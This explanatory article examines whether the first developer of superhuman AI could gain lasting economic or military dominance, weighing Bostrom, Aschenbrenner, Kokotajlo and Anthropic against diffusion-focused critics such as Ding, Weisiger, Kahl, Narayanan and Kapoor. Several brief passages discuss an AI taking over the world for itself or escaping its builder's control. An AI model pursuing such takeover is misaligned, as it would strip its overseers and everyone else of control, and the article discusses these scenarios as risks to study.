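# First-mover advantage in advanced AI and the inequality of power it could create

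## What a first-mover advantage in AI means

A first-mover advantage is the benefit of being first, whether to sell a product or to hold a weapon. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase can refer to a larger advantage than it does in business. Several companies are openly trying to build AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and some of the people who run or advise them believe the first to succeed could gain a lead in wealth and military power that nobody else could close. Other researchers expect any such lead to fade as the technology spreads, or expect rivals to act before anyone could win. Which view is right affects how fast states and companies should push ahead, what they should share, and who would end up without access.

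### Being first in business

The term "first-mover advantage" comes from research on companies. Business schools in the 1970s taught that the first firm into a market could lock in customers and leave its rivals struggling to catch up. *First-mover advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) surveyed the studies behind that advice and found much weaker evidence than the advice implied.

Lieberman and Montgomery described three ways in which being first can give a company an advantage. A pioneer may stay ahead technically because its costs fall with experience or because it wins a patent race. It may acquire scarce assets before others do. Its customers may also stay because switching would be expensive or inconvenient. All three have counterparts in AI. A company can learn from running its models for millions of users, secure chips and electricity under contract, and keep customers who have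 built their business software around one of its models.

Latecomers also have advantages. They can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and they can wait until it is clear which technology works and what buyers want. A change in technology may give them a new chance to enter the market, while the pioneer's habits make it slow to respond.

Later research mostly found an advantage for latecomers. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been overlooked by researchers, whose samples of "pioneers" therefore included many followers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that being first lowered long-run profits on average. Google, Microsoft and Facebook were all followers. Much seems to depend on the pace of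 change. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers did better where both the market and the technology evolved slowly. Consistent with this, a 2016 study of European mobile networks found that 2G pioneers lost their edge in market share and profit when 3G arrived. Lieberman himself concludes that being first "is better in some circumstances".

AI is changing very fast, so this evidence suggests that a lead in it should be short. But the evidence comes from products such as consumer goods and phone networks, which do not help to design their successors. AI might help to design its successor, and the stronger claims about AI depend on that possibility.

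### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do all, or nearly all, the economically valuable work that people can do. Definitions vary slightly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers less of the work but requires AI to do it better than people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in every important field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, notes that some experts use the word only for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined.

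A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as AI improves. Compute is the chips and computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI.

Two more terms describe ways the technology spreads. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it and, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), modify it without restriction. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that cannot build a frontier model from scratch may be able to pay for access to one, collect many of its answers, and train a cheaper model to imitate them.

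### Temporary and lasting advantage

Lieberman and Montgomery never suggested that a pioneer could make itself permanently unbeatable, but two later terms describe different advantages of that kind.

The older term is *decisive strategic advantage*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Whether a lead is large enough depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy. A state that could destroy all its rivals, but that they could destroy in return, does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

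Having such an advantage also differs from using it. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which summarizes Bostrom's chapter on the subject, separates his question of whether one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage from his question of whether that project would use it to form a "singleton", his word for a single decision-making agency at the highest global level. Bostrom's answer to the first question depends on how fast AI improves around the crucial point, because faster improvement makes a head start of a few months more valuable.

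*Decisive economic advantage* is a newer term and doesn't involve conquest. Sytsma (2026) introduced it in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, to describe a self-reinforcing economic lead. Better AI brings wider use and more income. The income pays for more hardware, and developers learn from the wider use how to improve the AI. The gap grows until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. By contrast, Sytsma's glossary defines a first-mover advantage as only an "initial, time-limited lead".

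Whether a first-mover advantage becomes a decisive economic advantage depends much more on whether the lead is growing than on how large it is. A country whose AI is three years ahead of its rival's has a large first-mover advantage, but that advantage will end if the rival gains a little ground every year. A country only three months ahead is on the way to a decisive economic advantage if its margin widens every year, even though it has little to show for its lead at first. The boundary lies where the forces that widen a lead become stronger than the forces that close it, such as imitation and the spread of knowledge. Sytsma therefore urges governments to watch which of these forces are stronger, as well as which capability milestones anyone has passed.

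An economic advantage of this kind might follow from a strategic advantage, or it might grow out of a modest lead even if there is no strategic advantage. It is not a strategic advantage by itself, because a far poorer rival can still have nuclear weapons.

### Three meanings of "lead"

People who argue about who leads in AI are often measuring different things. Some mean who has the best model. Others mean who uses AI most widely across their economy or army. Still others mean who has the most hardware, since hardware limits how much AI anyone can train or run. Sytsma tracks these as three separate gaps between leader and follower, in technology quality, deployment and hardware capacity.

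These kinds of lead don't always go together. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff may lead in the first sense and hardly at all in the second. The gap between the United States and China also varies greatly with the measure. Their models are months apart, but in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the power of the linked chips that train and run AI) and China had about 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

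The three leads probably also differ in how long they last. A rival can copy a model, by theft or distillation, much faster than it can build chip factories and power stations. A lead in wide use lasts somewhere in between, because a rival's firms have to reorganise their work before AI does much for them, and they can't steal those changes from others.

### Who the first mover could be

Grace, drawing on Bostrom, distinguishes the people who build a system from the people who control it. Thousands of engineers may work on a model while a government, a board of directors or a single executive decides what it does.

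Most policy writing treats the first mover as a state, but in the United States companies build advanced AI. Segal reports that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. It remains unclear whether the government or the companies are in charge there. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. In China, Segal sees little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, even if its interests and those of the technology firms do not always overlap.

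Bostrom thought a small group could develop advanced AI first if most of the necessary ideas were already public and only the last pieces were missing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting section to Grace's summary, thought this unlikely. He argued that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Budgets have grown since 2014, and by the same arithmetic a project with $100 billion would need about a hundredfold jump. That is still enormous, and an organisation with that much money is no longer small in Christiano's sense, though the number of people who control it may be small.

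Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes a similar choice in *Our principles* (2026). He writes that future power could be held by "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", which would presumably include OpenAI, or by people at large. He calls the second much better.

It matters who holds the lead because different holders answer to different people. Voters and courts can restrain an elected government. A government can restrain a company on its own soil if it notices in time, though Bostrom warned that a small project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to trace. It is much less clear who could restrain a few insiders whose AI had taken over the work of the staff they once depended on. Bostrom also considered a superintelligence acting for itself, and judged it more likely than a human group to use a decisive strategic advantage to form a singleton.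 There might also be no first mover. Grace observes that if many owners control copies of the same very capable AI, the AI can outperform the rest of humanity without giving any one owner a decisive advantage.

### How the idea reached governments

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which is sharply critical of the race idea, describes what followed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and for tighter export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or models abroad). In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment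 for making them. Jason Matheny, who helped bring about those controls, had earlier studied existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded.

ChatGPT came out a month later, and Bostrom's phrase began to circulate in Washington. According to Transformer, three beliefs took hold together: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Two essays from 2024 spread the argument further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals.

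The Trump administration still wanted to beat China in AI, but it sought a lead in use, whereas Biden's officials had been defending a lead in models and hardware. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI "czar", described victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, and the AI Action Plan of 2025 aimed to win "global dominance" through wide adoption of American products. This is closer to how Chinese planners talk about AI. China's AI+ Initiative, its broadest AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI, although the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" towards it.

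Belief in a lasting advantage affects policy whether or not it is correct. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race driven by that expectation as a serious security risk to the United States.

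### The field today

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models trail the leading closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by less than a year. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), which cites the panel's preliminary July report. Most other countries depend on those two. Middle powers such as Japan, India, South Korea and the Gulf states have substantial resources but cannot build frontier models on their own. They hope to become strong in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, data centres or energy, but Segal doubts that this will make them independent. The companies have also gained some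 of the standing of states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that executives from the frontier AI companies joined the G7 leaders at the table in Évian in the summer of 2026.

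## The case that the first to build superhuman AI gains lasting dominance

Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect AI to take over improving AI. Progress would then speed up, and a lead of a few months would become a lead of technological generations. The leader could use its better technology to grow rich, build weapons and stop anyone else from catching up. Each step depends on the one before, and proponents defend some steps much better than others.

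### How AI could speed up its own development

The argument begins with AI systems that can do AI research. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that automated researchers could fit a decade of human progress in algorithms into less than a year. He considers three obstacles plausible, but none strong enough to stop the acceleration: experiments need scarce chips, however clever the researcher; people may still have to do some part of the job that AI does badly; and new ideas may become harder to find.

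Better AI would then do better research, which would produce better AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the speed at which a system improves as the skilled effort going into it divided by how hard it is to improve. In his worked example, people supply a constant effort *c*, and the AI's capability *I* doubles every 18 months. Constant effort produces this growth only if improvement gets easier in proportion to *I*, so the rate of improvement is *c* × *I*. Once the AI adds its own effort, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*) × *I*. From what Bostrom called the crossover, when the AI contributes as much as people do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold gain takes just under 18 months, about as long as a single doubling took before.

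These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier. If each step instead became harder in proportion to the capability already reached, the rate of improvement would be proportional to (*c* + *I*) ÷ *I*. That ratio approaches a constant as *I* grows, so the AI would eventually improve linearly, no matter how much of the research it did. Bostrom offered his figures as an illustration and admitted that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI. He still thought a transition lasting years or less was more likely than one lasting decades.

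### What a lead of a few months would be worth

Suppose two companies are six months apart when the leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. In the six months before its rival does the same, the leader makes as much progress as it would once have made in five years. When the rival speeds up too, it is still six months behind, but that gap now equals five years of progress at the old rate.

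In Bostrom's example, progress accelerates near the end. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover, then three more to reach a superintelligence that far surpasses all of humanity combined. With a six-month head start, it reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He compared the two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap widens once the first rider passes the top and starts downhill.

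A six-month lead is not unusual. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the Cold War, from the atomic bomb to missiles with several warheads, and found that the second superpower trailed the first by one month to five years. If the move from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, such a gap would almost certainly leave one project with no close competitor. If it took decades, several projects would make the transition at the same time. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

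Rivals can also catch up by copying the leader's ideas. Bostrom replied that this becomes harder for a rival that falls too far behind, because it may no longer understand the leader's methods or may lack the equipment to use them. A project staffed by AI also has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach. This argument holds only while the leader can keep its secrets, and a company that sells its AI to the public gives its rivals something to study.

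The case depends heavily on how fast AI capabilities change. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Paul Christiano agreed that very fast changes would bring a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### The argument without a sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), later a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the conclusion could hold even in a more gradual transition. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still saw a chance of 30% or more that a single project would become able to take over the world.

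Kokotajlo started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. So on several occasions in the past three centuries, a 30-year lead over everyone else would have been enough for conquest. Nobody had such a lead, because the great powers kept pace with one another. But if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years would be enough. A project could build such a lead by using everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Kokotajlo expected spies and leaks to spread secrets about as slowly as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

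He overstated the value of a six-month lead, which he put at 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would be worth 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be 60 times faster for a six-month lead to equal the 30 years his historical argument requires.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the projects are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's progress instead comes from ideas that are open to everyone, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both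 cars, and the time between them shrinks. For the two companies above, a tenfold speed-up that reached both at once would cut a six-month lead to about 18 days.

"My original argument was wrong," he wrote. He now thought keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. But he thought the conclusion would probably still hold if one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research when a transition of several years began. The argument therefore requires the leader's acceleration to be largely its own, which is a much stronger condition than being ahead.

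### From better technology to dominance

Aschenbrenner covers the military and economic steps of the argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's historical comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence made technology advance ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. He thinks a few months might be enough if progress were even faster, because the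 leader's AI could hack armed forces with older technology and shut them down. He also claims that the leader could disarm a nuclear power, which is the most contested part of his case.

The leader's wealth would come from robots. Once robots can do physical work, factories can use them to build more robots, and Aschenbrenner thinks economic growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. Within a decade at most, the leader's economy would be far larger than everyone else's.

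Both steps require physical work, such as mining metals, building factories and testing weapons, and faster research doesn't speed all of it up equally. Aschenbrenner grants that "many frictions" could slow things down, but answers that a decisive military advantage doesn't require anything godlike. The Gulf War supports him on that point, since better sensors and guided weapons were enough for a decisive advantage there. But that advantage was over one country's conventional army, so it doesn't show that a technological leader could rule the world or that its lead would last.

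To make its dominance permanent, the leader has to act while it is ahead. In Bostrom's scenario, the leader disables the competing projects. Kokotajlo imagined a project that used its power to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to wait until it is clearly winning, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in exchange for accepting limits on who may have superintelligence. In all three cases, the leader has to choose to close off the competition, and everyone else has to be too weak to stop it in the meantime.

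Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in the subject. According to Fortune (2025), he turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund.

### Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a version of this argument to policymakers. The company wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier models by 2028, so that China would have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. Without that lead, Anthropic expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind, and China might gain more from its models by putting them to use faster.

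The case is partly political. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that limit on their power. Anthropic also believes that whoever builds the most advanced systems will shape the rules for using them.

Another part of the case is military. Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is its own model Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

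Anthropic's remaining reason is safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic argues that a large lead would relieve that pressure and make China more willing to negotiate. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

Anthropic believes the lead could widen by itself. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and its models increasingly help to build their successors. Aschenbrenner described the same feedback loop, but he relied mainly on secrecy to keep China from catching up, while Anthropic relies on chips, in which it sees a large and growing American advantage.

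Models are only one of four fronts on which Anthropic sees the two countries competing:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose AI the rest of the world's economy runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

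Anthropic considers intelligence the most important factor but doesn't think it is sufficient. China could make up for weaker models by quickly spreading cheap ones at home and abroad.

Anthropic also objects to the word "race", which it says "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest for advantage, whereas Bostrom's leader wins once and for all. The difference is smaller than it seems, because in Anthropic's favourable scenario a "commanding and expanding lead" strengthens the democratic coalition, which in turn strengthens the lead. This is close to what Sytsma means by a decisive economic advantage.

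Anthropic would profit from the policies it proposes. It asks the government to close loopholes that let Chinese companies obtain American chips, punish the distillation of American models, and promote exports of American AI. The first two would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the third would expand its market. Its arguments may still be sound, but it is not a neutral judge of how much a lead over those competitors matters.

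### Forecasts that can now be checked

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the last steps remain untested. Some of the forecasts leading up to them have come due.

Aschenbrenner forecast investment and test scores well. When he wrote, a leading model scored 60% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and he expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. By May 2026 the score had passed 94%, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which also credits him with seeing early that electricity would limit data centres more than chips would. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) found investment in computing infrastructure running ahead of his forecast. His best-known prediction, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", remains open until the end of 2027.

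He did worst on keeping rivals out. He expected open-weight models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades this as his one clear miss, because in June 2026 the best Chinese models were three to six months behind and contained real innovations of their own. He had also warned that, without much tighter security, China would obtain the key breakthroughs behind AGI by about mid-2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened. Anthropic's complaint is mostly about distillation and smuggled or rented chips. (Both reviews leaned heavily on Claude for their research, so they are rough guides.)

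In a pitch deck that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". There is little sign of that so far. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and asked the government to help extend the lead.

In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies receive huge investments and then "go quiet", hoarding their discoveries. The companies did receive the investments, but they have at most partly gone quiet. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, but the leading companies also sell powerful models to the public, which makes distillation possible.

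So far, proponents of the dominance view have predicted the growth of AI much better than the exclusion of rivals, and lasting dominance requires both. They can answer that the real acceleration is still to come. A three-month lead means little at the current pace, but at 50 times that pace it would equal more than 12 years of current progress. If their premises are right, today's narrow gaps are not reassuring. However, their central claim has no track record yet, because it depends on an acceleration that hasn't happened.

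### Whether the leader would control its own AI

The builder of a superintelligence can dominate others only if the superintelligence does what its builder wants. Amadori and colleagues identify this as the assumption that separates the dominance view from the view that superintelligence will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two camps largely agree on how powerful such a system would be. They also agree that people could not control it without first solving alignment, which means getting an AI to act according to its operators' goals.

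Those who expect a human winner reply that researchers can solve the problem in time. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years researchers could reliably diagnose problems in a model by examining its inner workings. He also said that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these dates, powerful AI may arrive years before reliable ways to diagnose its problems. Amodei described a race between the two.

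Aschenbrenner has a better reply: a lead gives a country time. A country two years ahead could pause for six months in the middle of the acceleration, or use a large share of its chips for alignment research, while a country two months ahead could do neither. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. But the leader would have to slow down just when each month of lead mattered most. A lead over China would also not slow the competition among American companies, any of which might overtake the one that paused.

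Kokotajlo worried in 2019 that an AI inside the leading project might take over the world for itself, and he never assumed that the leader would benefit. He is now executive director of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, and his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. In July 2026, the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the plan, as Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent so that neither felt it had to race.

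## The case that early leads fade as the technology spreads

Many scholars of economic history and of war doubt the dominance argument's assumption that whoever builds the most capable AI first will also gain the most from it. In their view, getting a whole country to use a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it. They call the spread of a technology from its first owners to everyone else *diffusion*.

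Slow diffusion would make a short head start less valuable. Suppose a technology takes 20 years to spread through an economy, and a rival country gets it six months late. The rival can catch up by the end if it adopts the technology about 3% faster. Better schools, managers and regulators could easily make that much difference.

### Ding's theory of technology and power

The fullest statement of this view is *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that some states gained more than others from past industrial revolutions mainly because they adopted new technology more widely, and that who introduced it mattered much less.

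His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which find uses across the whole economy, prompt further inventions and keep improving for decades. The light bulb raised productivity as people bought it, but the effect faded once everyone had one. The dynamo, which generates electricity, had a much larger effect, because electric power let people invent new machines and reorganise factories around them. The first commercial power stations opened in 1882, but electric motors didn't transform American factories until the 1920s.

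An older theory holds that a country rises by dominating the newest industries early and collecting the profits while it has few competitors. Ding thinks these profits are too brief, and the industries too small a part of the economy, to change the balance of power. He thinks the larger gains come later, as ordinary businesses in every sector adopt new technology. To get those gains, a country needs what he calls skill infrastructure: the schools, training programmes and professional bodies that produce many competent engineers and keep them in touch with new research.

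### How the United States overtook Britain

Ding illustrates the theory with the years from 1870 to 1914. Britain began the period as the leading industrial economy. The United States overtook it, although American chemists trailed German ones and Germany had looked like a strong candidate to replace Britain. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, German universities led in chemistry, and German companies were among the best at electrical equipment. Yet on Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, German income per person in 1913 was still only about 70% of the American level.

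Ding instead credits interchangeable manufacture, which meant making metal parts so uniform that any one would fit any copy of the product. American armouries had worked on this method of making guns since the early nineteenth century. It required specialised machine tools for cutting and shaping metal. The firms that built those tools carried the method from one industry to another, applying solutions developed for gunmakers to sewing machines, then bicycles, then cars.

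Britain knew about the method. In the 1850s the British government sent a committee to inspect American factories and bought American machines for its rifle works at Enfield. But British industry as a whole adopted the method more slowly than American industry did. Ding attributes much of the difference to the supply of mechanical engineers. American technical schools, and the colleges that Congress began to support with land grants in 1862, trained them in large numbers. Engineering societies promoted standard sizes for parts such as screws, so that one firm could use another's parts. Few of these engineers were distinguished scientists, but industry didn't need them to be in order to adopt the method.

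Ding finds a similar pattern in Britain's own earlier rise, and in Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late twentieth century despite its lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. But three cases are not many, and the findings depend heavily on which technology one treats as important in each. The theory also concerns economic power over decades, while a narrow lead can matter in a war much sooner. Germany's chemists did not make it the richest country in the world, but they enabled it to make explosives from nitrogen in the air when the British blockade cut off imported nitrates in the First World War.

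Ding is cautious about applying the theory to AI, since AI might not be a general-purpose technology. If it is one, he thinks the United States is currently better placed than China because its AI specialists are more likely to spread across the economy. He told The Wire China that political leaders are fixating on the wrong things in the AI race.

### What AGI could do for an army

Armies also have to adopt new technology, and their enemies respond to it. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the first country with a military AGI would gain real advantages, but smaller ones than most people expect. Weisiger takes no position on how soon AGI might arrive.

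AGI could make better decisions than a human commander, but competent enemies vary their methods to avoid being predictable. Even the best rock-paper-scissors player wins, on average, only a third of the rounds against someone who chooses at random. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception. If the French and British had recognized the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the attacking army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best gamble available, but that the gamble could still fail.

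Firepower also limits what clever generals can achieve. Troops who mass for an attack are easy to destroy, so modern armies disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. Even the best route through a well-prepared defence brings heavy losses, and Weisiger expects advanced AI to make such defences harder to attack. He also suspects that an early military AGI would have odd blind spots, as current AI does, and that a motivated enemy would find them.

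AGI could also act much faster than people, for example by directing swarms of drones. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have countered drones with jamming and even netting. Anything that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. The army with AGI would have to keep replacing its machines, so its factories would limit what it could do. AI well short of AGI, which an advanced rival might already have, would also provide much of the benefit of speed.

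Winning a war would not guarantee control afterwards either. The United States failed to remake Afghanistan and Iraq even though it had enough firepower. Weisiger doubts that AI could write propaganda good enough to make people act against their core interests, and he thinks people who suspected a message came from an enemy's AGI would resist harder. A country with AGI would also still face its rivals' nuclear weapons, which he thinks no rational leader would try to destroy in a first strike. He concludes that governments have little reason to pursue AGI in secret at top speed, and that wars to stop a rival's AGI are unlikely unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about it.

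Weisiger is less convincing on cyberattacks. He thinks they are the area where AGI is most likely to far outperform people, but argues that AGI would have no reliable way into systems kept off the internet. Yet the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian site with no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick.

Proponents of the dominance view could also object that Weisiger mostly imagines today's armies with a cleverer and faster commander, while the leader in Aschenbrenner's scenario has weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. Weisiger accepts that the Iraq War showed how badly an unprepared army fares against an elite one. Much of the disagreement between Weisiger and Aschenbrenner is therefore about how far behind another great power would fall.

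### Leading in one thing and trailing in another

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, who was the Pentagon's head of policy under President Biden, argues that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once rather than in a single race, and that an edge in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others. About six months earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses.

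Kahl thinks the United States clearly leads in the most capable models, though by less than it once seemed, and leads by much more in compute. But by January 2026 he considered the best Chinese models almost as good for everyday work such as translating documents or writing routine code. China could therefore lead in supplying cheap AI to other countries and in putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl calls the likely result "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity".

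Kahl thinks American policy has made this outcome more likely. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. Kahl worries that American firms would keep their lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms used the extra computing power to gain ground everywhere else.

Anthropic also divides the competition into several fronts but considers model capability the most important. If Kahl is right, a country could stay ahead in frontier models for years without dominating anyone. His argument is therefore more a case against total victory than a case that leads fade.

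Dan Wang, a writer on China and technology, takes a similar position in a passage that the Lowy Institute reproduces. He describes himself as a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage", and wants the United States to build more power plants, revive its manufacturing and work out how companies can use AI. He warns that China might otherwise do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck.

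### AI as a normal technology

The best-known account of why AI would take a long time to change society is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. It compares AI with electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is important, but they expect its effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance quickly.

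In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the argument and acknowledge Ding's influence. They describe four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank give an example. Language models lead to AI code editors, which let individuals make simple apps, and this may eventually lead to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model directly speeds up only the first.

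The last stage can be the slowest, because it often requires many people to agree. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the downsides of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or another outside constraint still slows the rest.

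They think people overestimate how quickly AI is adopted because they confuse adoption with deployment. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

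They also dismiss the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. They argue that curious early adopters produced that surge, and that a year later the figure had only doubled. Growth has been much stronger since then, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*. That weakens their point about growth, but the number of users doesn't show how much those users have changed the way they work.

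Their views on self-improving AI have shifted. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that could repeatedly improve itself, and that such AI would still face obstacles it could not remove by improving its own design. They admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

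Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will gather evidence on self-improvement and on the pace of diffusion. They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. But the dominance argument depends on the development that Narayanan names as a possible exception.

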